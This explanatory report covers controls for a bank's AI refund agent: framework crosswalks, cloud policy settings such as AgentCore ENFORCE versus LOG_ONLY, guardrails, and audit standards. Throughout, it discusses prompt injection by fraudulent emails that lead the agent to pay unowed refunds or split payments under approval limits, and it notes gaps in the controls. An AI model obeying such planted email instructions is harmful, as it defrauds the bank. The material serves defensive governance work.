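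MI-18 refers to three general security standards. The closest match is AC-6, the least-privilege control in NIST's SP 800-53. The second is A.9.1.2 in ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. MI-18 cites the 2013 edition, which ISO replaced in 2022. A.9.1.2 concerns access to networks and network services, so a bank could satisfy it by confining the agent's server to the right part of its network, while still letting the agent refund any amount. The third is the information-security booklet from the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, but MI-18 doesn't specify a passage.

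MI-18 also lists a NIST guide to restricting which programs may run (SP 800-167) and two OWASP entries (LLM06 and ASI05) as background to its advice on agents that can execute commands. The refund agent can't execute commands, so the bank's chain runs from RI-24 to MI-18 to AC-6. The last link needs care because the bank may have years of AC-6 records for its employees' accounts, which are not evidence about the refund tool.

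### A table for the refund agent

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has suggested controls for agents that make payments. These include human or dual approval above certain amounts, limits on direct access to payment systems, and audit trails, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. The bank could combine them with its existing controls as follows.

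| Risk | Control | Why it should interrupt the harm | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email causes the agent to request a refund above $500 that the bank does not owe | The payment system holds the refund until an authorised employee approves it | The hold is outside the model, so an email can't change it | The employee may trust a fluent but wrong summary |
| An outsider's email causes the agent to pay a smaller refund that the bank does not owe | A filter screens incoming email, and the payment system requires approval once a customer's refunds pass $500 in 30 days | The filter stops some attacks before the model reads them, and the 30-day total limits the loss from the others | Ten of every 100 fraudulent emails get past the filter, and some lead to payments below the total |
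| The agent splits a large refund into smaller ones, which avoids approval | The same 30-day total | The payment system counts the payments together | A fraudster may spread claims over several accounts |
| A thief uses the agent's credential to change addresses or open loans | The credential permits only transaction searches, refunds and replies | The bank's systems refuse all other requests | The thief can still request refunds |
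| The agent misreads the policy and pays small refunds that the bank does not owe | Staff check a sample of small refunds each week | They can spot a repeated error and correct its cause | The bank has already paid, and the sample may miss rare errors |
| The agent turns down badly spelled complaints more often than polished ones | Staff send pairs of test emails with the same facts but different spelling | A difference in outcomes reveals the unfair treatment | Some customers have already lost out |

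The 30-day total is new and addresses two risks, but staff would have to approve more than the present 12,000 refunds in six months. An audit trail has no row of its own because it doesn't stop a payment, but the employees who sample refunds would have little to examine without one.

### What a link between two requirements can mean

A crosswalk links the requirements in one document to those in another. NIST's IR 8477, a guide to mapping documents to one another, uses set theory for this. Treat each requirement as the set of things that an organisation must do to meet it. Requirement A can then relate to requirement B in five ways:

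- Equal: A and B require the same things, so evidence for one serves for the other.
- Subset: B requires everything in A and more, so a bank that meets B also meets A.
- Superset: A requires everything in B and more, so a bank that meets B has met only part of A.
- Intersecting: A and B have some things in common, and each also requires things that the other doesn't.
- No relationship: A and B have nothing in common.

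IR 8477 also allows for supportive relations, in which one requirement helps achieve another without being part of it. For example, giving each agent its own identity supports an audit log, because the log can then record which agent made a payment.

The Secure Controls Framework, a general catalogue of security controls, publishes crosswalks that use the set relations and score each link's strength. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST SP 800-172* (2026) gives an equal link a score of 10, and an intersecting link between an access requirement and a control on asset inventories a score of 3. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026) covers ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Most of the links in the opening clauses of that crosswalk are intersecting, with a score of 5.

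Subset links form chains: if A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. Intersecting links don't. Suppose three requirements apply to the bank:

- A: an employee approves large refunds and records the reason.
- B: staff record the reason for each approval and keep the records for seven years.
- C: the bank keeps its records for seven years and encrypts them.

A and B both require a recorded reason, and B and C both require seven years of storage, but A and C have nothing in common. A bank that encrypted its archive and then claimed credit for approving refunds would be wrong, even though the links from A to B and from B to C are both correct.

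In the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk, clause 4.1, on understanding the organisation and its context, intersects with a control on strategic security planning (PRM-01.1) and one on the environmental impact of AI (AAT-17.2). A company could write an excellent security plan without measuring its electricity use.

People chain links anyway because it saves a lot of work. Comparing 18 frameworks directly with one another takes 153 crosswalks (18 × 17 ÷ 2), while comparing each with a central catalogue takes only 18. The Secure Controls Framework is one such catalogue. Its control GOV-02, on publishing policies and procedures, intersects with the AI policy clause of ISO/IEC 42001 and, according to *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025), with GOVERN 1.0 in NIST's AI risk framework. The ISO clause and GOVERN 1.0 may well overlap, but confirming that requires reading both.

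### Do the frameworks cover agents?

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) maps 70 AI risks to 18 laws, standards and research taxonomies. Auditors at Eticas, which sells AI audits, made the links by hand and labelled each one as an exact, close, broad, narrow or related match. They treat the links as tentative because those documents keep changing.

Their entry on worse outcomes for protected groups has ten links, nine labelled "close" and one "broad". They avoided exact matches partly because a harm and a process are different kinds of thing, but even "close" seems generous for some of these links. One is to an ISO control that requires an impact assessment, which is a process. Another is to the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring, which they describe as narrower than the Act's general duty on bias.

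Galdon Clavell and colleagues found that few frameworks cover risks specific to agents. Their agent category has a close or exact match in five of the 18 frameworks, a weaker match in two and no match in 11. Their bias and fairness category has a close or exact match in 12. They conclude that an audit of an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 would be incomplete, and that auditors should add a source written for agents, such as OWASP's list.

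"None in 11" exaggerates the gap, though the gap is real. Five of the 11 are specialised documents on subjects such as privacy, bias or transparency, which nobody would expect to cover agents. Environmental impact has close matches in only four frameworks, yet Galdon Clavell and colleagues call its coverage "strong but narrower". A blank also means only that a framework has no matching risk. ISO/IEC 42001 has a blank for agents, but its control on event logs still applies to the refund agent. It is more worrying that neither the EU AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the two legal instruments among the 18, has a close match for agents.

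### Errors in published crosswalks

One consultancy's crosswalk assigns audit logging to control A.10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, but that control concerns how an organisation divides responsibilities with suppliers, customers and other parties. Event logs have their own control, A.6.2.8, and FINOS also lists "AI system recording of event logs" as a separate item in its crosswalk to the standard. A bank that followed the consultancy's crosswalk would file its logs under A.10.2. Its auditor would then find no evidence under A.6.2.8 and irrelevant evidence under A.10.2.

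Such mistakes are hard for readers to catch because ISO charges for its standards. The Secure Controls Framework's crosswalk replaces the ISO text with a note advising readers to buy a licensed copy. Its title also refers to a 2024 edition, although it maps the 2023 edition, and the title of the NIST crosswalk has "AT 100-1" instead of "AI 100-1". These errors are trivial, but a reader without the standard can't check the clause numbers for similar ones.

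The tables also include mappers' opinions. In its notes on clause 4.1, the Secure Controls Framework argues that the clause mentions climate change only "to push a political agenda", but still links the clause to its environmental control.

ARC also has numbering problems. The ten risks that remain for the research assistant include RISK-053 and RISK-054, but the register ends at RISK-046. They also include RISK-009, which an appendix scores as not relevant. The app-building agent has 48 applicable risks, more than the register contains. Khoo and colleagues probably took the examples from an earlier draft with different numbers.

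FINOS's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give the type of each link or the reason for it. For example, it lists eight FINOS mitigations beside the standard's control on operation and monitoring, ranging from pinning the model's version to monitoring spending, but doesn't show how much of the control each one meets. FINOS's *Regulatory References* now covers 13 outside documents or groups of rules, and a new edition of any of them could make some links wrong.

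One way to check a mapping is to have two people make it separately and compare the results. Galdon Clavell and colleagues report no such comparison for the Eticas links. The percentage of risk-control pairs on which the mappers agree can be high even when they disagree about most of the links, because most risks and controls are unrelated. Suppose two bank employees consider the same 100 pairs and each marks ten as linked, but only five of their choices are the same. They agree on 90 pairs, but 85 of those are pairs that both left blank. Of the 15 pairs that at least one of them linked, they agree on only five, or a third.

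Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Two people who each marked ten pairs at random would agree on 82% of pairs on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The bank could use the same test to compare an employee with a language model.

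### Why the number of mapped controls doesn't measure safety

The number of controls that the bank has mapped, which a manager may want to report as progress, depends heavily on the counting method. ARC's control numbers end at CTRL-0088, but LatticeFlow AI gives a total of 108, probably because it counts a control again under each risk it addresses. The first three risks have 14 links to controls, but only to eight different ones. LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* divides Singapore's national framework into 18 risks and 94 controls, although IMDA itself names five types of risk.

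Grading the links is an improvement. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AICM v1 / Coverage Analysis* estimates how well SP 800-53 covers each of the 243 objectives in the first version of the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix. It rates coverage as full for 37, substantial for 161, partial for 43 and weak for two, and average coverage is 74.4%. It also describes the gaps. For example, SP 800-53 covers audit policies in general but not policies on auditing AI models. However, the average only measures how far the two documents overlap, so a bank could meet every requirement they share and still be exposed to the attack that matters most to it.

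The number of controls linked to a risk can reveal little about how much protection they provide. Suppose the bank buys a second email filter, which adds one control to its table. Like the first, it stops 90 of the 100 fraudulent emails a month that would fool the agent. If the two filters' mistakes are independent, the second catches nine of the ten emails the first misses, and one gets through. If both filters learned from the same past attacks and miss the same ten emails, all ten still get through.

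Galdon Clavell and colleagues link the leakage of personal information to seven outside frameworks, then grade a model on that risk using published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023. The benchmark's researchers placed email addresses in the text the model was reading and recorded how often it disclosed them. The risk's seven links were the same in every case, but the disclosure rate was 0% when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three.

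## How does a control become a setting in a cloud service?

A control in a catalogue describes a result, and an engineer has to get software to produce it. Many organisations rent that software from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, and the engineer switches on the right services and configures them.

A bank applying MI-18, FINOS's least-privilege mitigation, first turns it into a testable requirement, such as "the agent cannot pay a refund above $500 unless an authorised employee has approved it". Next, the bank picks a service that can enforce the requirement. On AWS, this could be Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. Finally, an engineer writes a rule about refund amounts, attaches it to the gateway that carries the agent's tool calls, and sets a field called "mode". AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*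 lists two possible values for this field: ENFORCE, which blocks calls that break the rules, and LOG_ONLY, which records them and lets them through.

A mapping that names only "AgentCore Policy" doesn't show whether a bank blocks every improper call or none. Some parts of a control never become settings. For example, an employee has to write the business reasons that MI-18 requires.

### Rules outside the model

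An instruction in the agent's prompt can't enforce the $500 limit, because a persuasive email or an ordinary mistake could still lead the model to request $900. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends checking each request before other software carries it out. The check then applies regardless of why the model made the request.

AgentCore's gateway sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent requests a refund, the policy engine checks the caller, the tool and the inputs, including the amount, against rules written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. The engine refuses any request that no rule permits, and one rule forbidding a request overrides any that permit it. The same request always gets the same decision. The fraudster's email is not among the inputs, so its wording can't influence the decision. The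 service became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

One of AWS's sample rules permits refunds of less than $500. The bank could not copy it unchanged, because its own policy lets the agent pay exactly $500. The sample rule would also block larger refunds at the gateway, before they reached the payment system where employees approve them. The bank could instead give the agent two tools, one that pays refunds of up to $500 and one that places larger refunds in the approval queue, and apply the limit only to the first.

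AWS accepts that checks in a tool's own code are more robust than prompts, but argues that they become hard to audit once developers scatter them across many tools. This is less of a problem for a bank with one agent and one way to pay. The hold in the payment system may be a stronger control than the gateway rule, because it applies to every request for money, not just those that pass through the gateway. The gateway rule is a useful second check, and becomes more valuable as the bank adds tools.

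Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, so software can analyse its rules mathematically. The analysis can find a rule that never permits anything, such as one that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. It can also compare two versions of the rules. In AWS's example, someone adds a condition to the exception that keeps limited-edition products out of a bulk discount. The edit looks stricter, but the discount now covers an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old version would have refused. But the analysis can't check whether a rule does what the bank intended. If the bank enters 500 to mean $500 and the refund tool takes amounts in cents, the limit is $5, and the rule is still logically sound.

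A rule also depends on where its information comes from. According to AWS's documentation, policies can check largely the tool's input parameters, so a rule can check that a refund is for $480 but not that the customer deserves it. Adding a parameter called "duplicate charge confirmed" wouldn't help, because the model fills it in and a misled model would write "true". In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier is safer to use because it comes from the login token, which the model can't alter. The bank would do better to have the payment system check for the duplicate charge.

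### Rules with a memory

AgentCore also supports rules that depend on what happened earlier in a session, which is a series of requests that share an identifier. Engineers write these rules in Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar. A rule that keeps a running total could block the second of two $450 refunds to the same customer.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can look back 24 hours at most, and only within the current session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts a new count. If the customer writes again the next day, or the bank's software opens a new session for her second email, the agent can pay another $450. The payment system therefore still has to enforce the bank's limit of $500 per customer over 30 days. InfoQ (2026) adds that Cedar's automated analysis is unavailable for a set of rules that uses session history. If the bank added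 a rule about sequences of payments, it would lose a way to find mistakes in its rules.

### Four controls on three clouds

The next table lists four controls for the refund agent, each with a testable requirement and the services that could meet it. The Google Cloud column uses product names from 2025, so a bank should check them against Google's current documentation.

| Control and requirement | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud (2025 names) |
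|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate identity and least privilege.** Nobody else uses the agent's identity, and it can only search transactions, request refunds and send replies | AgentCore Identity; an Identity and Access Management (IAM) role that allows only those tools | Entra Agent ID; an agent identity with only the necessary roles and permissions | A service account with narrow IAM roles |
| **Limits on tool calls.** The agent can make at most ten refund requests a minute | An AgentCore Gateway rate limit on the refund tool | An API Management rate limit on the refund tool's interface | An Apigee quota on the refund tool's interface |
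| **Input and output filtering.** Software scans each email for planted instructions before the model reads it, and each reply for other people's personal data | Bedrock Guardrails, with the prompt-attack and personal-data filters set to block | A Foundry guardrail with Prompt Shields and the personal-data control, set to "annotate and block" | A Model Armor template that covers prompt injection and sensitive data |
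| **Logging.** For any refund, staff can find who requested it, what the agent had read and whether a rule allowed it | CloudTrail, CloudWatch and Bedrock invocation logging | Purview auditing and Foundry Control Plane traces | Cloud Audit Logs, with data-access logs switched on, and traces from the agent's own code |

The products in the table are possible starting points, and none meets a requirement just by being listed. For example, an agent can have its own identity and still have far too much access. In Microsoft's system, administrators create agent identities from a template called a blueprint. According to Microsoft, permissions granted to the blueprint can pass to every agent made from it. If the bank used one blueprint for its refund agent and a new loan agent, each could end up with access meant for the other. A tester at Compass Security (2026) found no restriction on assigning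 an agent identity to Azure roles such as Owner, which gives full control over resources. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) made temporary, as-needed access available for agents in a preview, which customers can try before general release.

Azure's call-limit entry uses a general product for managing interfaces between programs. InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists a standalone Azure AI Gateway among Microsoft's November announcements, so the usual place for this setting may change. A call limit restricts only how often an agent makes calls, so a deceived agent issuing ten $480 refunds a minute could pay out $288,000 in an hour without exceeding the limit.

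Whether a filter checks the email for planted instructions depends on how the email reaches the model. Microsoft's Prompt Shields can scan both user input and tool output for such instructions. If the refund agent fetches its emails through a tool, a guardrail set to scan only user input would miss the fraudster's message. If the bank's code instead pastes the email into the prompt, a developer has to mark it as a document before the service can check it for planted instructions, according to Microsoft's instructions for configuring guardrails.

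Logging usually takes more than one service. AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* separates records of what happened from records of why. CloudTrail can show which identity called which AWS interface and when. The bank needs Bedrock's invocation logs and its own tracing of the agent's steps to find out what prompt the agent received and what reasoning it wrote. The reasoning a model writes down may still not be what led to its choice. Microsoft's traces on Azure cover inputs, reasoning steps and tool calls.

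### The AWS scoping matrix

How many of these settings an agent needs depends partly on how freely it acts. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four scopes and illustrates them with a meeting scheduler:

- Scope 1, no agency: a person asks for free times, and the agent suggests some but can't book anything.
- Scope 2, prescribed agency: the agent prepares the invitations and a person approves them before they go out.
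- Scope 3, supervised agency: a person asks for a meeting, and the agent chooses a time and sends the invitations itself.
- Scope 4, full agency: the agent reads in the meeting notes that people agreed to meet next week, and sends invitations without anyone asking it to.

AWS places an agent in scope 3 or higher, rather than scope 2, if it can change anything without a person approving that specific action. The refund agent needs approval for a $900 refund, which fits scope 2, but it pays $60 by itself, so the bank has to place it in at least scope 3. The boundary with scope 4 is less clear. Scope 3 agents start when a person asks, and the refund agent starts when a customer emails, without any request from an employee. A cautious bank would therefore also use some of the scope 4 controls.

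The matrix then names six security dimensions to consider in every scope:

- Identity context covers who the agent is and on whose behalf it acts. A customer should not be able to use the agent to see another customer's account.
- Data, memory and state protection covers what the agent stores. One customer's complaint should not affect how the agent handles the next.
- Audit and logging covers records of actions and the reasons for them.
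- Agent and foundation-model controls include filters and isolation from other systems.
- Agency boundaries and policies set what the agent may do, through technical limits as well as documents.
- Orchestration covers how tools, services and other agents work together, including approval steps and ways to undo half-finished work.

AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision* adds controls as the scope rises. Scope 1 needs only the organisation's existing controls. Scope 2 adds human approval and tighter permissions, scope 3 adds content filters, threat detection and a trail back to the person who started the task, and scope 4 adds continuous evaluation and incident-response procedures for AI. This conflicts with the *AWS AI Security Framework*, which recommends content filters from the start, even for a chatbot that takes no action. The framework's advice looks safer for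 any system that reads text from strangers, because a scope 1 agent can still pass bad information to the employee who acts on it.

The scopes measure how independently an agent acts, not what is at stake. An agent that books meeting rooms and one that moves money can both be in scope 3, although a mistake by the second costs much more. The bank should therefore assess impact as well as using the matrix, for example with IMDA's questions about whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions.

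AWS also maps the six dimensions to parts of ISO/IEC 42001, but gets three of the six titles wrong. It describes Annex A.4 as impact assessment, A.5 as policies and A.8 as operation. In the standard, A.4 covers resources, A.5 covers impact assessment and A.8 covers information for interested parties. A bank that copied this mapping would file its permission rules as evidence of impact assessment.

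### Who is responsible for what

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers, an arrangement called shared responsibility. AWS is responsible for its buildings, its hardware and the software behind its services. The bank is responsible for what it builds on them, including the agent's code, data, permissions and settings. AWS makes the customer responsible for the code that carries out the model's requests. The agent can pay a refund that the bank doesn't owe even when every AWS service works as promised.

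AWS concludes that organisations can protect an agent largely with controls they already have. An agent on an employee's laptop inherits all of the employee's files and credentials, whereas one on AWS gets only the permissions in its role. This is a good reason to move agents off laptops, but role permissions are less help with business decisions. An IAM role can determine whether the agent may call the refund function, but not whether a $900 refund is too large.

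AWS has a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon Bedrock also has authorisations from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services, at the high level in one government region and the moderate level in the commercial US regions. The assessors examined AWS's systems and management, not the bank's account, so they could not have noticed that an engineer had left the policy engine in LOG_ONLY. AWS tells regulated customers that they remain compliant only if they add appropriate controls to their own applications. It also warns that some models on Bedrock don't share the service's FedRAMP status, so a customer has to check the model as well as the service.

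A provider's certificate is still the right evidence for matters the bank can't inspect, such as who can enter a data centre, but it is not evidence that the refund agent has least privilege. Microsoft describes its agent identity product as enabling "consistent policy enforcement when configured", and the customer has to configure it.

### One requirement for several providers

FINOS's *Automated Governance is Within Reach* describes Common Cloud Controls, an open standard for financial firms that is separate from FINOS's AI framework. The standard's controls don't depend on any provider's products, so a bank that uses two clouds doesn't have to write each requirement twice. Each control comes with assessment requirements, which are narrow statements that a test can confirm or refute. Engineers turn these statements into scans, code checks or trials of how a system behaves, and can stop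 a new system from going live if it fails these tests. A core catalogue holds the common definitions, and other catalogues apply them to particular technologies.

For example, Open Security Architecture's *FINOS Common Cloud Controls* lists CCC-C04, "Log All Access and Changes". FINOS may have renumbered it, so a bank should take the code from the current catalogue. The bank might write its own test for this control: "When an administrator changes the refund agent's permissions, the log shows who changed what, and when." A tester could make a harmless change on each cloud and look for the entry in AWS CloudTrail, Microsoft Entra's audit log or Google's Cloud Audit Logs. The requirement and the standard for passing are the same on each cloud, although the commands and record formats differ.

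A requirement without product names also lasts longer. Microsoft recently renamed several roles that control access to its AI services. For example, "Azure AI User" became "Foundry User". A bank whose requirement mentioned the old name would have to edit the requirement, even though the access had not changed.

FINOS hopes that providers will certify against this standard once instead of answering each bank separately. Its steering committee has members from Citi, Morgan Stanley, BlackRock and other firms, but none from AWS, Microsoft or Google. FINOS's *Defining Best Practices Around Cloud Security* announces an extension of the standard to AI services. A shared standard can cover only what many firms need, so the bank would still have to add its own $500 limit.

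Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) introduced the Agent Control Specification, an open format for rules that apply at five checkpoints: input, the model, stored state, tool execution and output. Developers keep the rules in a file that can move with the agent from one platform to another. Microsoft justifies the project by saying that "written policies do not translate into working runtime controls". A Common Cloud Controls requirement could describe what to test, and a rule in Microsoft's format could do the blocking.

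### What a service name leaves open

If the bank's records list "AgentCore Policy" beside the refund limit, a reader can't tell whether the limit is enforced. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two AgentCore settings that can take the value LOG_ONLY, one for a single rule and one for the whole policy engine. A rule can block a call only if the rule is set to ACTIVE and the engine to ENFORCE. The other three combinations only produce logs.

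The labels are easy to misread. In AWS's sample list of policies, a violence filter has the status "ACTIVE" although its enforcement mode is LOG_ONLY, so it blocks nothing. A reviewer also has to check the engine's mode, which is in the gateway's configuration. LOG_ONLY is useful for seeing how many genuine refunds a new rule would have blocked, but the bank may forget to change the setting afterwards.

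A setting can also miss some of an agent's actions. AgentCore's rules apply only to calls that pass through the gateway. If a developer gives the agent a direct connection to the payment system, the agent's requests skip the rules, unless the payment system accepts requests only from the gateway. Organisations split their work among many cloud accounts, and a setting in one account may have no effect in another. Dogwood's rules about past actions work only if the gateway and all its tools are in the same AWS account and region.

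Azure has similar gaps. In June 2026, Microsoft's guardrails for agents were still in preview and covered only agents that developers had built in its Foundry Agent Service. An agent from elsewhere could appear in the same management console without this protection. A guardrail on an agent also replaces the one on its model. If the model's guardrail scans for planted instructions and the bank gives the agent one that looks only for personal data, the scan for planted instructions is lost. When calling a model directly, a developer can override the bank's usual guardrail for a single request by naming a different one in it. Policies can mandate a minimum set of guardrail controls, but someone has to create them. In November, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) listed guardrails with custom rules as a private preview, so a bank outside the preview could not yet use them.

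Controls also differ in how they fail, even on the same gateway. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* warns that rate limits fail open by default. If the service that counts calls is unavailable, the gateway lets every call through, and AWS advises customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security. The rules about past actions are stricter in at least one case, because the gateway rejects any request that arrives without a session identifier. Failing open is poorly suited to a limit on payments, though it suits a limit meant to keep the service running smoothly.

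A service that is on and covers every route may still be set up wrongly for the job. Microsoft's filters for violence and similar content have a threshold that customers can set to low, medium or high. At "low", the filter flags content of low severity and above, and at "high" it flags only the most severe content. But the documentation reverses this, calling "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive. An engineer who relied on these descriptions and chose "high" for safety would get the weakest filter of the three. Microsoft's guided setup also recommends spotlighting, a defence against planted instructions, for agents that call tools, but the overview of guardrails lists spotlighting as having no effect on agents.

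A long list of services can also protect against a different attack from the one the bank faces. AWS illustrates its advice with a user who claims to be the chief executive and asks a chatbot for every customer's credit card number. The request meets ten layers of defence, from a login check to monitoring for unusual behaviour. The fraudster who emails the bank about a $480 refund doesn't have to log in. The agent has permission to use the refund tool, the amount is within the limit, and the reply contains no one else's data for an output filter to remove. Encryption keys don't help either, because he isn't trying to read a database. Of the ten layers, the input filter has the best chance of stopping the payment, and monitoring might detect a pattern after the bank has paid several such refunds.

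## What separates a listed control from one that operates?

A manager at the bank who reports that the refund approval rule is "in place" could be making any of five claims:

- The rule is on the list: the bank's risk table names it as the control for large refunds that the bank doesn't owe.
- The bank has implemented it: the payment system contains the hold, and the bank uses it.
- Its design is effective: the bank will not make those payments if the software and the staff do what the rule prescribes.
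- It operated throughout a period: from January to June, the payment system held large refunds until an authorised employee approved them.
- It reduced the harm: the bank lost less money to unjustified refunds than it would have lost without the rule.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because it can be true while an earlier or later one is false. For example, a payment cap that an engineer added years ago may work every day without appearing on any list, and a badly designed rule can operate perfectly.

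### From the list to the payment system

The risk table proves that someone considered the risk and listed a rule in response, but not that anyone built the hold. The risk team could write the rule while the developers, busy with the launch, leave the hold for a later release. The agent would then pay $900 refunds by itself, even though the table lists a control for that risk.

Auditors of US public companies follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under one of these, *AS 2110*, a company has implemented a control if the control exists and the company is using it. An auditor can't establish this just by asking staff, and must also watch the control in use or inspect documents. At the bank, the auditor could follow one $900 refund from the customer's email to the approval queue and confirm that the refund isn't paid until an employee approves it. A screenshot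 of the rule would not be enough, because a gateway rule in LOG_ONLY mode exists but blocks nothing.

### Design effectiveness

One held refund doesn't show that the hold is the right control. Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for auditing a company's internal control over financial reporting, the auditor tests a control's design by assuming that people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. The design is effective if the control would then meet the company's control objectives and be able to prevent or detect errors or fraud that could make the accounts materially wrong.

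The approval rule's $500 limit applies to each payment, so two $450 refunds to one customer pass. More careful staff would not help, because neither refund reaches them. The 30-day total is meant to fix this flaw, which the PCAOB calls a deficiency in design. The term also covers a necessary control that is missing.

Whether the two payments count as a failure depends on the bank's objective. The original rule is well designed if the objective is to stop any single payment above $500 from leaving without approval, but it fails if the objective is to stop any customer from receiving more than $500 without approval. A bank could therefore pass a design test by writing a narrower objective.

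The second half of the PCAOB's definition, about errors and fraud, limits this trick only where the sums are large. The bank's 12,000 large refunds total more than $6 million over six months, which may be immaterial in a big bank's accounts. AS 2201 doesn't require auditors to test a control whose failure could not lead to a material misstatement. So although its definitions suit the refund agent well, an auditor could approve the bank's financial controls without looking at the agent. The bank has to set a stricter objective itself and have someone test against it.

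### Operating effectiveness

Under AS 2201, a control operates effectively if it works as designed and the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. Suppose the bank's specification requires the payment system to hold every large refund, but the software releases the money whenever the approval service is down. The control fails even though its design is sound. If the specification had required the system to release payments during an outage, the same loss would come from a design flaw, and the bank would have to change the specification as well as the code.

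A one-day outage would let through about 66 large refunds, or 0.55% of the six-month total. According to the PCAOB, a control can be effective despite some deviations, because controls give reasonable rather than absolute assurance. But the auditor also has to consider what the deviations imply. An outage that lets through 66 refunds would be a different problem from 66 scattered employee errors, because a fraudster who notices the outage can send as many claims as possible while it lasts.

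The requirement for authority and competence catches failures that a count of approvals would miss. All 12,000 refunds could have a recorded approval, even if some came from a temporary worker whom nobody had trained or authorised. The wording also assumes that a person or ordinary software performs the control. If the bank let a second agent approve refunds, it would have to decide what competence means for a model that may treat the same request differently the next day.

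AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they usually provide, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again independently. Asking alone is never sufficient. An auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. A single $900 refund that goes out unapproved gives the auditor a reason to doubt the hold, but one held refund is little evidence about the other 11,999.

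### A date or a period

The bank can't inspect every supplier's controls, so it often relies on a SOC 2 report. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant assesses a service provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. Suppose the bank rents its approval service from a supplier that has such a report.

In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the supplier's controls were suitably designed on a single date, such as 30 June, but not whether they had operated effectively in the months before. The report would still be correct if a fault on 1 July released every payment.

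A Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period. In an example from a Cloud Security Alliance article, an auditor samples former employees and confirms that the company removed their access. The report describes each test and its result, so the bank can look for deviations that the overall opinion doesn't mention.

The period a Type 2 report covers varies. Wolters Kluwer (2022) says 6 to 12 months is usual, and Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* gives a range of 6 to 18 months. But the Type 2 report for ATPI (2025), a travel-management company, covers only three months, from 1 December 2024 to 28 February 2025. A control that runs once a quarter might have operated only once in that time.

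ATPI's report also covers only security and availability. SOC 2's other three categories are confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Processing integrity concerns whether a system handles transactions completely and accurately, so the bank would want it in a report on an approval service. A supplier could have a clean Type 2 report that doesn't cover processing integrity.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), the auditor reports on whether the controls in the company's description give reasonable assurance that it met its service commitments and system requirements. If the supplier promised only to hold individual payments above $500, it did not break that promise by letting the two $450 payments through. So the bank has to compare the supplier's promises with the bank's own objective.

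The current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA is revising them. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the draft's new points cover subjects including AI governance, model monitoring and prompt manipulation. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them early. The AICPA is also consulting on the criteria for describing a system in a SOC 2 report (*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). For now, a bank that wants to know whether a supplier's defences against prompt injection were tested should look for that test in the supplier's SOC 2 report rather than assume that every such report includes one.

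An AS 2201 opinion falls between the two types. It applies to a single date, the end of the company's financial year, but the auditor needs evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient time beforehand, which may be less than the full year. Suppose the bank's payment system released refunds without approval during outages until the bank fixed the hold in April. The auditor could test the repaired hold and correctly conclude that it was effective on 31 December, even though the bank had made unapproved payments earlier in the year. A reader who wants to know about those payments needs a report that covers the months before the fix.

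### Did the control reduce the harm?

Suppose the hold worked for all six months and authorised employees approved all 12,000 large refunds. The bank's records would look the same whether every request was sound or the staff had clicked "approve" without reading.

If the rule requires only an authorised employee's approval, the control operated in both cases. If it also requires the employee to compare the request with the customer's transactions, approving without looking is a deviation. It would help to write that check into the bank's rule, because an auditor could then test for it. Even so, the control could operate without preventing the loss, because an employee might make the comparison conscientiously and still believe a fluent but false explanation from the agent.

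A lack of known losses doesn't show that a control works. AS 2201 requires auditors to test a control directly rather than infer that it works from finding no errors in the accounts. It also requires them to judge a weakness by what could go wrong, whether or not anything has. A bank with no known fraud in its large refunds may have an excellent control, may have faced no attempted fraud so far, or may have paid fraudulent refunds without noticing.

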